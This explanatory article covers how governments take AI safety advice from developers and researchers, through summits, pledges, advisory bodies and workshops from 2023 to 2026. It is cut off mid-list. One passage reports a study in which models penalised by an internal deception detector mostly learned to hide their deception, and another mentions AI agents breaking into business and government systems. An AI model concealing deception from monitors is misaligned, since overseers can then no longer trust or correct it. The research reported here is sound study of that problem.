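# Technologists as government advisers on AI safety, and meetings between AI developers and governments

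## What are these meetings and advisory bodies, and who takes part in them?

Governments learn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) largely from the people who build it. Officials meet those people at international summits, put them on advisory councils, hire them into government testing centres and negotiate public promises with their employers. The current series of meetings began on 1 November 2023, when the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. On 3 December 2026, members of US President Donald Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies accepted dates for several internal safety checks, CNA reported. Nearly everything companies agreed to at such meetings between those dates was voluntary.

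The Bletchley guest list gives a fair idea of who takes part. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official register of confirmed attendees, has 46 entries for universities, research institutes and civil society, 40 for companies and a few groups that work with them, 27 for governments other than the host, and 7 for multilateral bodies such as the United Nations. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and consumer bodies. Being on the register did not guarantee a seat at the main table, where Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* counted only three civil society representatives.

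### The vocabulary

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. One example is testing whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The White House used the word in December 2026, when it said the six companies would monitor "the alignment of models" so that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

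A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *Our mission*, from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, ties the word "frontier" to whatever models are the state of the art at the time, so a company that stops improving its models can fall out of the category.

A technologist is someone whose standing comes from building or researching the technology, whoever employs them. For example, Yoshua Bengio is a university researcher whom the British government chose to chair an international report on the science of AI risk. A builder is a technologist or executive at a company that develops AI, and so has a stake in the policy under discussion. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* describes a call on 15 September 2026 in which Tom Brown, Anthropic's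 chief compute officer, took part as a builder and discussed AI risks with the US Commerce Secretary and the Pentagon's technology chief.

A convening is an organised meeting with a chosen guest list and an intended output, such as Bletchley, whose main output was a declaration. An advisory body is a standing group that gives a government recommendations but has no power to decide. One example is the US president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

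Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials only, as when governments negotiate the wording of a treaty. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together, for instance at a workshop where a ministry's negotiators and university researchers go through the same test results. Track 2 talks include no officials. An example would be a closed weekend meeting where Chinese and American scientists discuss loss of control over AI.

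A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that no law enforces. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for handling severe risks from their models. Four more have joined since, and twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

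An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first at the time of Bletchley and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American one started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the wording has changed, because the order gives the new term the old legal definition for now, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains.

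Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. An example would be a testing centre that softened its findings to please the firms it tests. ABC News reported in November 2026 that some critics fear this could happen at CAISSI, now that its officials answer informally to a White House office.

### Five kinds of setting

Builders and officials meet in settings that differ in who issues the invitation and in what comes out at the end.

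| Setting | Who calls it | Who attends | What it produces | Does the product bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government summit | A host government, sometimes with a co-host | Ministers, developers, academics, some civil society groups | A declaration and plans for further work | No; governments sign a political text |
| Research conference or unofficial dialogue | Universities, institutes, non-profit groups | Researchers, and officials if it is Track 1.5 | Papers and joint statements | No |
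| Talks among rival companies | The companies or their association | Company staff | Shared methods and practices | Not unless the companies make a contract, which competition law may forbid |
| Advisers inside government | A president, minister or agency | Technologists on the payroll or on a council | Test results, reports, recommendations | No, until an official with legal power acts on them |
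| Negotiated pledge | A government, with companies it selects | Senior officials and executives | A list of promises, sometimes with dates | No law enforces it |

Real events often mix these. Bletchley was a summit, but companies there also pledged to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Rival companies can talk through an association or directly. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum described it in *Our purpose* as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions". In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief said that his company had been talking about safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

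These meetings can matter even when they produce a text that binds nobody, because that text can serve as a first draft for one that does. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes a line from the White House Accord, the pledge that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026, to the effect that its steps might later become law. Meetings also shape how officials understand the technology, and that understanding depends on who takes part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international session whose organisers first spent six months gathering more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first. A different set of participants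 would probably have given the organisers a different order of priorities.

### Why governments turn to builders

The most obvious reason to include the companies is that they have the models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which only they can supply. A public version may refuse a dangerous request, which shows the examiner how well the safeguard works but little about what the model could do without it.

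Companies agree to provide this access voluntarily, and they can be late in doing so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to.

Another reason is computing power, because frontier models need data centres on a scale that no testing office could pay for. The companies whose leaders came to the White House in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on such infrastructure, the Associated Press reported. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The two sums pay for different things, but the gap is too large for the centre to learn by training a frontier model of its own.

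Other participants are specialists, many of whom work for the AI companies or recently did. In April 2026 the US government hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but was out of the post four days later. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of a principled concern about conflicts of interest. It does show how hard the post is to fill. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and in November 2026 the centre still had no permanent director.

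The people who know most about frontier AI also have the most to gain or lose from what governments do about it. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, raised this conflict of interest at the end of the Bletchley summit. He said that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework."

A large AI company may gain from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. At Bletchley, executives of medium-sized firms complained that only companies with the largest models could get in, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned that a handful of private actors could entrench their dominance. AI developers also disagree publicly about regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a more measured pace of development. Within days,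 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, The Straits Times reported. Officials therefore have good reason to check advice from someone with a stake, but they cannot tell from the stake alone in which direction the advice might be wrong.

Governments also have interests in these meetings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among CAISSI's duties both testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which gives the office its own reasons to prefer some findings to others. Critics fear that its closeness to the White House will lead to political interference with its results, while others expect the connection to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

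### Informing, recommending and deciding

People who say that technologists should "have a say" in AI policy may mean that they should inform, recommend, or decide. Informing means supplying facts, such as what a model did in a test, what a safeguard costs, or how an accident happened. Recommending means proposing a course of action, which requires both facts and a view about which risks are worth taking. Deciding means choosing the course of action, with the authority to enforce it and responsibility for the result.

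If a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into bank networks and tells the government, it is informing the government. If a council of experts then proposes that the government examine every such model before release, it is making a recommendation. The legislature decides when it passes or rejects a law requiring those examinations. The developer may have been indispensable at the start, but that doesn't entitle it to control the decision.

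Existing bodies fit the scheme fairly well. The science report that Bengio chairs is meant to inform policymakers. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes its purpose as a shared understanding of the risks among them. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group set up in October 2026, has 120 days to develop recommendations. Trump made a decision himself in June 2026, when he ordered officials to finish a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* mentions.

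In practice the roles are hard to separate, partly because one person can hold several. Andrew Ferguson helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which makes recommendations, and also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Wording also obscures the differences between roles. The statement "This model is safe enough to release" includes a judgement about how much danger other people should accept, which no test can determine, even though the statement sounds like a test result.

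Voluntary pledges make it hardest to separate advising from deciding, because where a government sets no rule, the company decides what to do, even if everyone involved describes its role as advice. Under the White House Accord, the companies build their own internal controls and hire their own outside auditors. In December 2026 they committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor any of this, according to ABC News.

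### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **1–2 November 2023.** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration carries the support of 28 countries and the European Union, by the count of the UK government (2023).
- **21 May 2024.** Companies at the Seoul summit accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **11 February 2025.** The United States and Britain decline to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris summit, which 60 countries accept, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*.
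- **June 2025.** The US Commerce Department drops "safety" from the name of its institute but leaves its main role more or less unchanged, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* observed.
- **February 2026.** India hosts the AI Impact Summit. MeriTalk noted the stress on "industry-led voluntary measures" in the New Delhi Declaration.
- **May 2026.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test their models before release.
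- **August 2026.** The White House calls in developers for a briefing on its framework for voluntary model reviews.
- **29 September 2026.** Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign the White House Accord.
- **4 October 2026.** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.
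- **3 December 2026.** Members of the administration's AI task force meet the six companies and set the first dates for carrying out the Accord.

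## How is a summit between governments and AI developers organised?

The host government makes most of the important decisions about a summit before it begins. It picks a theme, draws up the guest list, negotiates a text with other governments and asks companies for promises that it can announce at the summit. The meeting lasts a day or two, much of it behind closed doors, and usually ends with the announcement of the next host. The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 followed each of these steps, and the British government left fairly full records of it.

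### Theme and guest list

In June 2023 Sunak agreed with Joe Biden, then US president, that Britain would host a summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). By the autumn the plan was narrower. The UK government's official web page for the event, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), gave two aims: to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and to discuss how countries could reduce them together.

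A summit's theme strongly influences who counts as an expert. At a summit on frontier risk, organisers would find it hard to leave out the companies that train frontier models, while a trade union that has studied automated hiring seems marginal. The same union would be among the first invited to a summit on AI in the workplace.

Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who led the planning of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, expected about 100 attendees, drawn from cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), his reasons were that the venue is small and that he wanted a focused meeting, far smaller than the annual UN climate conferences.

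The size of the building explains little, because the government could have chosen somewhere bigger than Bletchley, the wartime home of Britain's codebreakers. The limit was also loose. The UK government's register has 120 entries without counting the host, so one person from each would have exceeded Clifford's figure. A cap on numbers also can't explain how the organisers shared out the places. The register has three separate entries for the University of Oxford and its institutes, and none for a trade union. Half of the 40 industry guests were headquartered in the United States, and 18 of the 34 technology companies among them were large, established firms, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

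Focus is a better argument for keeping the group small. A small group with a narrow subject can agree on a text quickly, and in this one the United States, China and India all supported the same document. But small groups don't always agree. President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting on AI safety in November 2026 with about 50 participants, and only six governments signed its declaration.

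The organisers evidently admitted some smaller companies that worked on AI risk. The register includes Trail of Bits, a computer security consultancy, and Conjecture, a small London start-up, neither of which was training models on anything like OpenAI's scale. Axios reported complaints from medium-sized firms that only companies with the largest models could get in. The register doesn't quite support that, but an ordinary software firm that used other companies' models still had no obvious way in.

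The register's heading "Academia and civil society" also covers a wide mix of organisations. About 18 of its 46 entries are universities or parts of universities. Another is Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that is also on the industry list. Rights groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League are a minority, which helps to explain why civil society had so few seats in the main discussions.

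Critics made their case outside the main discussions. Civil society groups invited to the summit published a statement asking governments to regulate the harms that AI already does to people's rights and daily lives, and trade unions made a similar demand in an open letter. The government had gathered comments from hundreds of British organisations and individuals in the weeks before the summit, but that kind of consultation doesn't let people take part when delegates discuss which risks to put first.

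Outsiders also could not easily check who had attended. In January 2024, the Labour MP Andrew Western asked the UK government for the names of the attendees. It answered that it would publish a more detailed list in due course and was following data protection procedures in the meantime.

### Texts and promises prepared in advance

Officials normally settle a summit declaration before their leaders meet, because ministers cannot negotiate every clause with two dozen counterparts in an afternoon. Britain, for example, released the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day of its summit. The governments that endorsed it recognised that the most powerful models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks but did not commit to passing any laws.

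The ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also gave the figure of 28 governments, but Axios reported 27, perhaps because it left out Britain. Counting the European Union as a separate party brings the total to 29.

Companies made their promises in a separate process. Before the summit, the government published an overview of safety practices that a frontier developer might adopt. Seven companies responded with their own policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This method requires little of a government. It describes good practice, and any developer that publishes nothing will stand out at a summit full of journalists. But the government had no power to send back a poor policy, and could only let the public read and compare what the companies published.

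Hosts also bring funding. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million to support AI development in Africa. Such funding gives countries without a frontier developer a benefit from a meeting about other countries' models.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the summit on 1 November, according to a copy of the government's announcement on nen.press. The first day was largely roundtable discussions with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. UKAuthority's *UK government stages AI safety summit* lists risk thresholds among the subjects. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer should add safeguards or stop, for example when a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) also lists the broader topics of election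 disruption, the erosion of social trust and worsening global inequality.

Delegates got information from the British government as well as from the companies. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a technical team, gave demonstrations, and the government circulated its own discussion paper on what frontier models could do. The minister told Parliament that attendees left thinking misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing, although they disagreed about which risks should come first. He was reporting on his own government's event, so he had good reason to stress the agreement.

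The sessions produced the plan for testing new models and support for Bengio's scientific report. Axios pointed out that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. Groups with no part in a summit's programme also use it to make announcements. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, used this one to publish five principles for responsible AI.

Naming the next host matters because the series has no permanent staff. Unless another government takes over the work, nobody is responsible for checking what happened to the promises. South Korea agreed to co-host a small online summit within six months of Bletchley, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit after a year. Both took place later than planned, and the Paris summit opened fifteen months after Bletchley.

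### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The word "Safety" was dropped from the summits' official titles after the AI Safety Summit of 2023. The later meetings were called the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit, held in Paris, and the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi.

The Seoul summit stayed close to the original subject of safety. Companies made safety commitments, and world leaders agreed to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes for research and testing, according to OODA Loop. The companies still attended mainly as developers of a technology that might be dangerous.

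At the Paris summit, companies also took part as investors and employers. Macron closed the first day with a speech at the Grand Palais, in which he thanked entrepreneurs and investors alongside ministers and heads of state, according to the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Union presented a plan worth €200 billion, three-quarters of it from large companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Several dozen companies agreed on six objectives for the trustworthy use of AI, as mind's *Companies commit to responsible AI in the workplace* reported. Commitments about how employers introduce software are useful to their staff, but have little to do with what a frontier model might do.

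The Paris declaration reflected the same priorities. The French text published by the Gendarmerie nationale covers innovation, the avoidance of market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Safety is now one of six qualities listed in the English version from the Prime Minister of Canada, under which AI should be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Like the earlier summit texts, the declaration applied only to civilian uses of AI.

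Sources again differ on how many signed. The Brussels Times reported 58 countries, eWeek 60, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* a little over 60. Late additions and signatories that are not countries probably explain the difference. Two governments, Britain and the United States, refused to sign. Britain cited "national interest", a phrase that could cover almost any objection. US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" that could stifle the industry.

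India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit and argued there that the technological revolution must not leave the global South behind. He then hosted the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where the declaration favoured voluntary measures led by industry. Over four summits, the governments had gone from asking how to test dangerous models to asking how more people could benefit from useful ones. Both are reasonable subjects, but developers face fewer awkward questions when a summit is about benefits.

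### Did a wider guest list push safety aside?

The number of governments endorsing the declaration roughly doubled between Bletchley and Paris, while safety went from the main subject to a minor one. The increase in governments could have caused the change in subject, because a country with no frontier developer has little control over how OpenAI tests its models and may need skills, equipment and investment more urgently. The governments' preference for capacity-building in the consultation that Brookings described fits this explanation.

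But most of the other groups in that consultation preferred safety, so a host who invited more researchers and civil society groups, rather than more governments, might have ended up with a stronger safety agenda. The Bletchley summit also kept to its theme with less wealthy countries on its register, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

A simpler explanation is that the host chooses the theme first and then invites people who suit it. France wanted investment, so it organised its 2025 summit to attract it. A US administration hostile to AI regulation had also taken office three weeks earlier. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but the host's choice of theme seems to matter more than the number of guests.

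Macron's later meetings support this reading. On 9 November 2026 he held his discussion of AI safety from the Élysée Palace. On 2 December he met eight European companies there, including Airbus, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, to launch projects that would speed up AI in Europe. He said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Mistral took part in both events, but Macron had changed the question from safety to acceleration, and the answers changed too.

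A host can also put both questions to the same audience. When the leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November, they heard from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of profound risks to humanity. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported that Mensch urged them to invest more and faster. His company stood to gain from that advice, so it made sense for the leaders to hear also from someone who wasn't building a company. The European Commission's president still called for Europe to "accelerate" after the meeting, while the president of the European Council gave equal weight to benefits and risks.

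### Safety returns in 2026

Safety returned to the top of the agenda during 2026, partly because AI agents had tried to break into the systems of businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Access to AI models had also become a concern. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply. Days later the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had lunch with more than a dozen AI executives at their summit in France. Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), so European interest in joint rules was partly an interest in access to the models.

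At the lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks impartially. He added that the companies alone should not decide the technology's future. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, afterwards described the consensus as "we need something".

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI. Altman spoke at the UN Security Council the next day. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), he said that OpenAI would slow down and called for national and international standards. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also briefed the council.

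Unlike a summit, the Security Council has a fixed membership. An executive can speak there by invitation but has no vote and signs nothing. The Council can also make decisions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

Macron's meeting of 9 November returned to the summit model and was held largely by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone joined. So did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. The list in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* includes no official from the European Union, which makes the AI law that applies in France.

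The meeting produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and warn each other earlier about serious incidents. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to be able to shut their systems down when something goes wrong.

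The Élysée text also lists the earlier work it builds on, including the company commitments from Seoul, the G7 lunch and the Security Council meeting. That passage does not mention Macron's own summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The omission fits the impression that the Paris summit left few safety measures to build on, though an omission in a diplomatic text is weak evidence.

Early reports, such as one by Libnanews (2026), gave the number of participating companies as seven, but the Canadian government's published list has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, so did four non-profit organisations, including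 Bengio's research organisation LawZero. Companies and governments therefore signed the same document, whereas only governments signed the Bletchley declaration.

Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). However, the United States was not among the first signatories, and neither were Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which joined the discussion. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

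At least eight of the ten signatories had also sent their leaders to the G7 lunch in June. Google DeepMind and Meta had sent theirs too, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that Google, Meta and China had not signed. Several of the signatories are small European or Asian developers. Their promise to accept outside testing is welcome, but it reduces the largest risks less than the same promise from Google would.

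The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. A sceptic could have said the same about Bletchley three years earlier. In some ways the Paris Call is more specific, since it calls for companies to provide shutdown mechanisms and publish results. However, far fewer governments support it, and any that want to test whether a company has kept its word will first have to agree with the others on how to do so.

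### The plan for Manchester in 2027

Britain hopes to turn these texts into a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the British prime minister, announced the plan in September 2026 and presented his country as an honest broker. He repeated the plan to Macron and the others on 9 November. Takaichi wants Japan to host an AI summit, and Macron supported the idea in April, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

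Burnham later told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

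The preparations follow the same order as Bletchley's. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so other governments will have a text to debate nearly a year before leaders meet in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027.

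Burnham has also started with the developers. He telephoned or met Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a Saturday shortly before the hearing, and planned to speak to Altman within days. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should be doing. Answers to the last question could include recommendations about rules for their own companies, so he needs other advice to weigh against theirs. Burnham said that elected governments must shape the technology's future, and he can get technical advice from the institute, which doesn't sell AI.

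The G20 will be a harder setting than Bletchley in one respect. Sunak could choose which governments to invite, but the G20 has a fixed membership that includes the United States and China, and its leaders adopt joint texts by consensus. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump has rejected the push for global rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico article, cites Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further difficulties. A "coalition of the willing", the phrase in its headline, could agree sooner than the G20, but if the United States stayed out, most of the leading developers would be headquartered in a country that had not accepted the rules.

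## How do researchers' conferences and unofficial dialogues on AI safety work?

Researchers can meet without waiting for their governments to agree on anything. An organiser invites experts, gives them a subject and publishes the result, which no country has to accept. That makes it easier to bring together people from rival states and companies.

### What the organiser decides

As at a summit, the organisers of a conference normally choose its subject, and the funders have a say in whether another is held. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs the Alignment Workshops, where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. Its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the organisation's main backers for 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging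 Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum supports the AI Safety Fund, so some of the money probably comes from companies whose models FAR.AI studies. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share.

FAR.AI also does paid work for developers. In its policy *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from that work. The policy allows it to withhold findings that would help attackers, such as an unfixed flaw, but not findings that would only harm a company's competitive position. These rules let outsiders see the conflict of interest but don't remove it. An organiser who wants Google DeepMind's researchers to come back has a reason to be polite to them even if Google pays nothing.

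Organisers also decide how people get in. In July 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT took and reviewed applications for its *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security*, whose partners included Microsoft and Google. Unlike personal invitations, applications can bring in good people the organiser has never heard of.

A conference's size also affects what it can do. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to its 2026 conference in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The talks included one on an index of AI and human rights and another on an index of AI and democratic values, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. A conference this large can cover subjects that fifty specialists in model testing might never discuss, but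 800 people could hardly agree on a single text in a day.

The number of speakers from each company affects what other attendees can learn. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises talks by 34 speakers, of whom eight worked at Google DeepMind, four at the UK AI Security Institute, two at the European Union's AI Office, and none at OpenAI or Anthropic. The officials there heard more about Google DeepMind's research than about its rivals'.

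Company researchers can bring information that officials badly need. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an example that Noam Brown of OpenAI gave at the next workshop. When Brown took thinking time into account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of the previous model on a cybersecurity test. The improvement looks small from the scores alone, 82% against 79%, because the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered.

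Brown suggested solving this by testing models at several computing budgets and extrapolating from the results. Examiners can't just let each model think until it stops improving, because the newest ones are still improving after tens of millions of tokens (small chunks of text). Without extrapolating, a testing office with little money could clear a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a rich attacker. Brown's advice also makes his employer look better, since it implies that GPT-5.5 is better than its score, but officials can check this by running the same test at several budgets.

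Rules on quotation affect how frankly people speak. The *London Alignment Workshop* was off the record by default, including conversations in the corridors and messages on the event's platforms. Journalists could attend but could report a remark only if the participant explicitly agreed or a speaker in the main hall chose to go on the record. FAR.AI later put recordings of the talks online. Under such rules, a company researcher can tell a regulator privately that a safeguard is weaker than it looks. The regulator learns something useful but can't cite it, and nobody else can check it.

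Organisers also choose whether to have research reviewed before it is presented. At large machine-learning conferences such as ICML, reviewers read each paper before it is accepted. The Alignment Workshops have a programme committee and also welcome early results, so the quality of the evidence varies from talk to talk. In Seoul, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented a paper that had just received an honourable mention at ICML. He had tried to train deception out of models by penalising them whenever a detector inside the model flagged it. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the models to hide their deception, although at some settings they became honest. Other speakers may present unreviewed work, so an official in the audience would need to ask what has been reviewed.

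Finally, the organiser chooses the output:

- Proceedings are a collection of papers, whose authors can contradict one another.
- A research agenda requires the participants to agree on what is worth studying.
- A signed statement usually requires them to agree on what someone should do, and to put their names to it.

A signed statement is the easiest of these for a minister to use, but it gives the organiser the strongest reason to invite people who already agree.

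FAR.AI holds partly separate events for researchers and policymakers. According to its list of *Past Events*, 80 machine-learning researchers attended the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023, and staff from industry laboratories helped organise it. Since 2025 FAR.AI has also held a yearly conference in Washington that introduces policymakers to technical experts.

### The Singapore Consensus

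Singapore's government wanted a text that policymakers could use. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025 and planned for 50 experts, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, but the official list, *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), has 111 entries. Many researchers were probably already in the city for a machine-learning conference, which had about 8,500 participants according to the minister Josephine Teo's *Opening Remarks* (2025).

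The Singapore meeting came ten weeks after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He helped plan the meeting and write its report, so he was hoping to find agreement.

A planning committee of eight academics, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) before the meeting. They worked from Bengio's international science report and published research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone attending received the draft and could comment in writing or in person, and the committee revised it several times.

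The day left about five hours for discussion, going by Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025). That isn't much time for more than a hundred people to agree on a field's research priorities. Most of the priorities must have been settled in the first draft and the written comments, which gave the eight people who wrote the draft a lot of influence.

No company had a seat on that committee. Of the 106 contributors the report lists, 11 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. The list also includes staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes, but nobody from the American one. All of them contributed as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

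The report sorts research into three areas:

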